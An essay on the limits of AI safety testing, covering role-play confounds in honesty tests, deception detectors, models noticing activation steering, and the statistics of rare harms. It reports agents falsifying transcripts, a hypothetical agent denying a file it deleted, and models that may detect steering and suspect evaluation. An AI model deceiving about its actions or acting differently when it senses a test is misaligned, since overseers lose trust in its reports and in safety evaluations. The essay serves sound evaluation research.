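Role-play also makes test results ambiguous, because an alarm that responds to a model's false statement may be detecting fiction rather than deception. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

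A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and usually changed its answer only when given strong evidence or something like a jailbreak. The researchers think Gemini may have believed the claim, in which case its answer was an honest mistake.

To test a deception detector, researchers could look for statements that the model represents as false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could use cases where the model writes down its plan to deceive, but a detector tested only on those cases might just be recognising text about deceiving. They could also try to plant a false belief or a habit of lying in the model, but it might not actually hold the belief or intend to lie.

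Real agents may provide better examples because their actions can be checked against what they say. If a coding agent deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there, the deletion is evidence that the report is false. Researchers could collect cases like the one METR found at OpenAI, where agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a habit that training had rewarded.

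A detector also depends on deceptive answers having something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a kind of attack that a chess program often plays. The program may have no component for that attack, because each instance results from its general search for good moves. Deception could similarly result from general planning and have no feature of its own. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies could work on strategic deception, but they object that researchers can't yet check whether it does.

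### When a model notices the steering

Steering lets researchers change one thing inside a model and watch what happens. If the model detects the change, it may react to the detection as well as to the steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, added a direction for a word such as "dust" or "poetry", and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without steering, it never reported an injected thought.

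Steering might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this by steering Opus 4.1 the same way while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. Smaller models can fail this check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards "yes".

Other studies suggest that models detect something unusual without identifying it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that two larger open models distinguished steered runs from normal ones better than chance, but could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that models can detect an anomaly and then invent its content. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning small models to detect steering raised their success rate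 to up to 95.5 per cent.

A model's ability to notice steering is a particular problem for tests of evaluation awareness. Researchers steer against the model's representation of being tested so that it will behave as it would in real use. If the model notices that someone has altered its activations, it has a new reason to suspect a test. The LessWrong post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises this concern about the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.6. It accepts that a model may notice the steering without changing its behaviour, but notes that the results don't show whether this happened.

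Random directions don't fully control for this effect, because models detect them less often. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 detected no random directions until they were about four times as strong as the concept directions, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Directions for harmless but meaningful concepts, such as the train-related ones Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, are a better control.

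For now, the effect is probably small in most steering tests. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Few safety tests give the model even that much of a hint. However, Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models he tested, and later models may do better. The problem is smaller when steering is itself the safeguard, because the same steering applies in the test and in real use.

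### Harms too rare to appear in a test

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

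$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* trials without a failure, a researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on Anthropic's 100 general honeypots, so its true failure rate on similar prompts could still have been as high as 3 per cent.

If a model caused a serious harm once in 100,000 requests, it would cause about 100 a day at ten million requests a day. The table shows how little a typical test would reveal.

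| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

A developer would need about 300,000 trials without failure to show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the automated judge detects only 80 per cent of failures, the number rises to 375,000. If the judge also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, someone would have to check several thousand false alarms.

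Showing that a safeguard *reduces* a rare harm takes even more data. Suppose steering halves the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Researchers would need about 4.7 million requests with steering and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. They would expect only about 47 harms without steering and 24 with it.

Researchers can use fewer trials if they test where harm is likely. If all the harm comes from one type of request that makes up a thousandth of the traffic, the failure rate within that type is 1 in 100, and 300 trials are enough to test for it. This works only if they have identified every type of request that leads to the harm.

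Testers can also learn more from each trial by estimating the probability that a request produces the harmful behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer will usually look safe in a single trial, but its probability still helps to estimate how bad the worst requests are likely to be. The largest probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests, so the paper could forecast them for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained.

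Both the 3/*n* rule and these forecasts assume the test requests resemble real ones. Twenty-four versions of one question are not 24 independent trials, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence of safety against someone who keeps rewriting a request until it works.

### Evidence that would answer these objections

To guard against choices that make results look too good, researchers would preregister the test by publishing the feature, the steering strength, the prompts, the baselines and the result that would count as success. Casper suggested something similar in 2024. To check whether the model could still produce the behaviour in other ways, a separate team would try to bring it back with the safeguard on, and the researchers would report how much effort that took.

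Independent replication would show whether a result depends on the particular SAE used. Another team would train its own SAE on the same model with a different random seed, choose a feature by the published rules and repeat the test. The developer would repeat this process after each model update. For closed models, outside teams would need access to activations, which developers rarely give.

Researchers would get better evidence on deception from a shared collection of cases in which an agent's actions contradict its statements, with several people judging each case before anyone runs a detector on it. They could also plant deception by several methods and test the detector on methods not used to build it. In steering tests, they could add harmless concepts at the same strength as a control and count how often the model remarks on something unusual.

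To test a safeguard against rare harms, developers need trials on live traffic. A developer could first run a feature-based alarm without letting it block anything, and compare what it flags with what the existing monitors find. To test steering, the developer could randomly assign conversations to the current system with or without steering, then count harmful answers, refused harmless requests and complaints in each group. Every user would keep the existing protection, and a large service could reach millions of conversations quickly. For harms so severe that even one is unacceptable, developers would instead have to rely on simulations and on attacks by people hired to defeat the safeguard.
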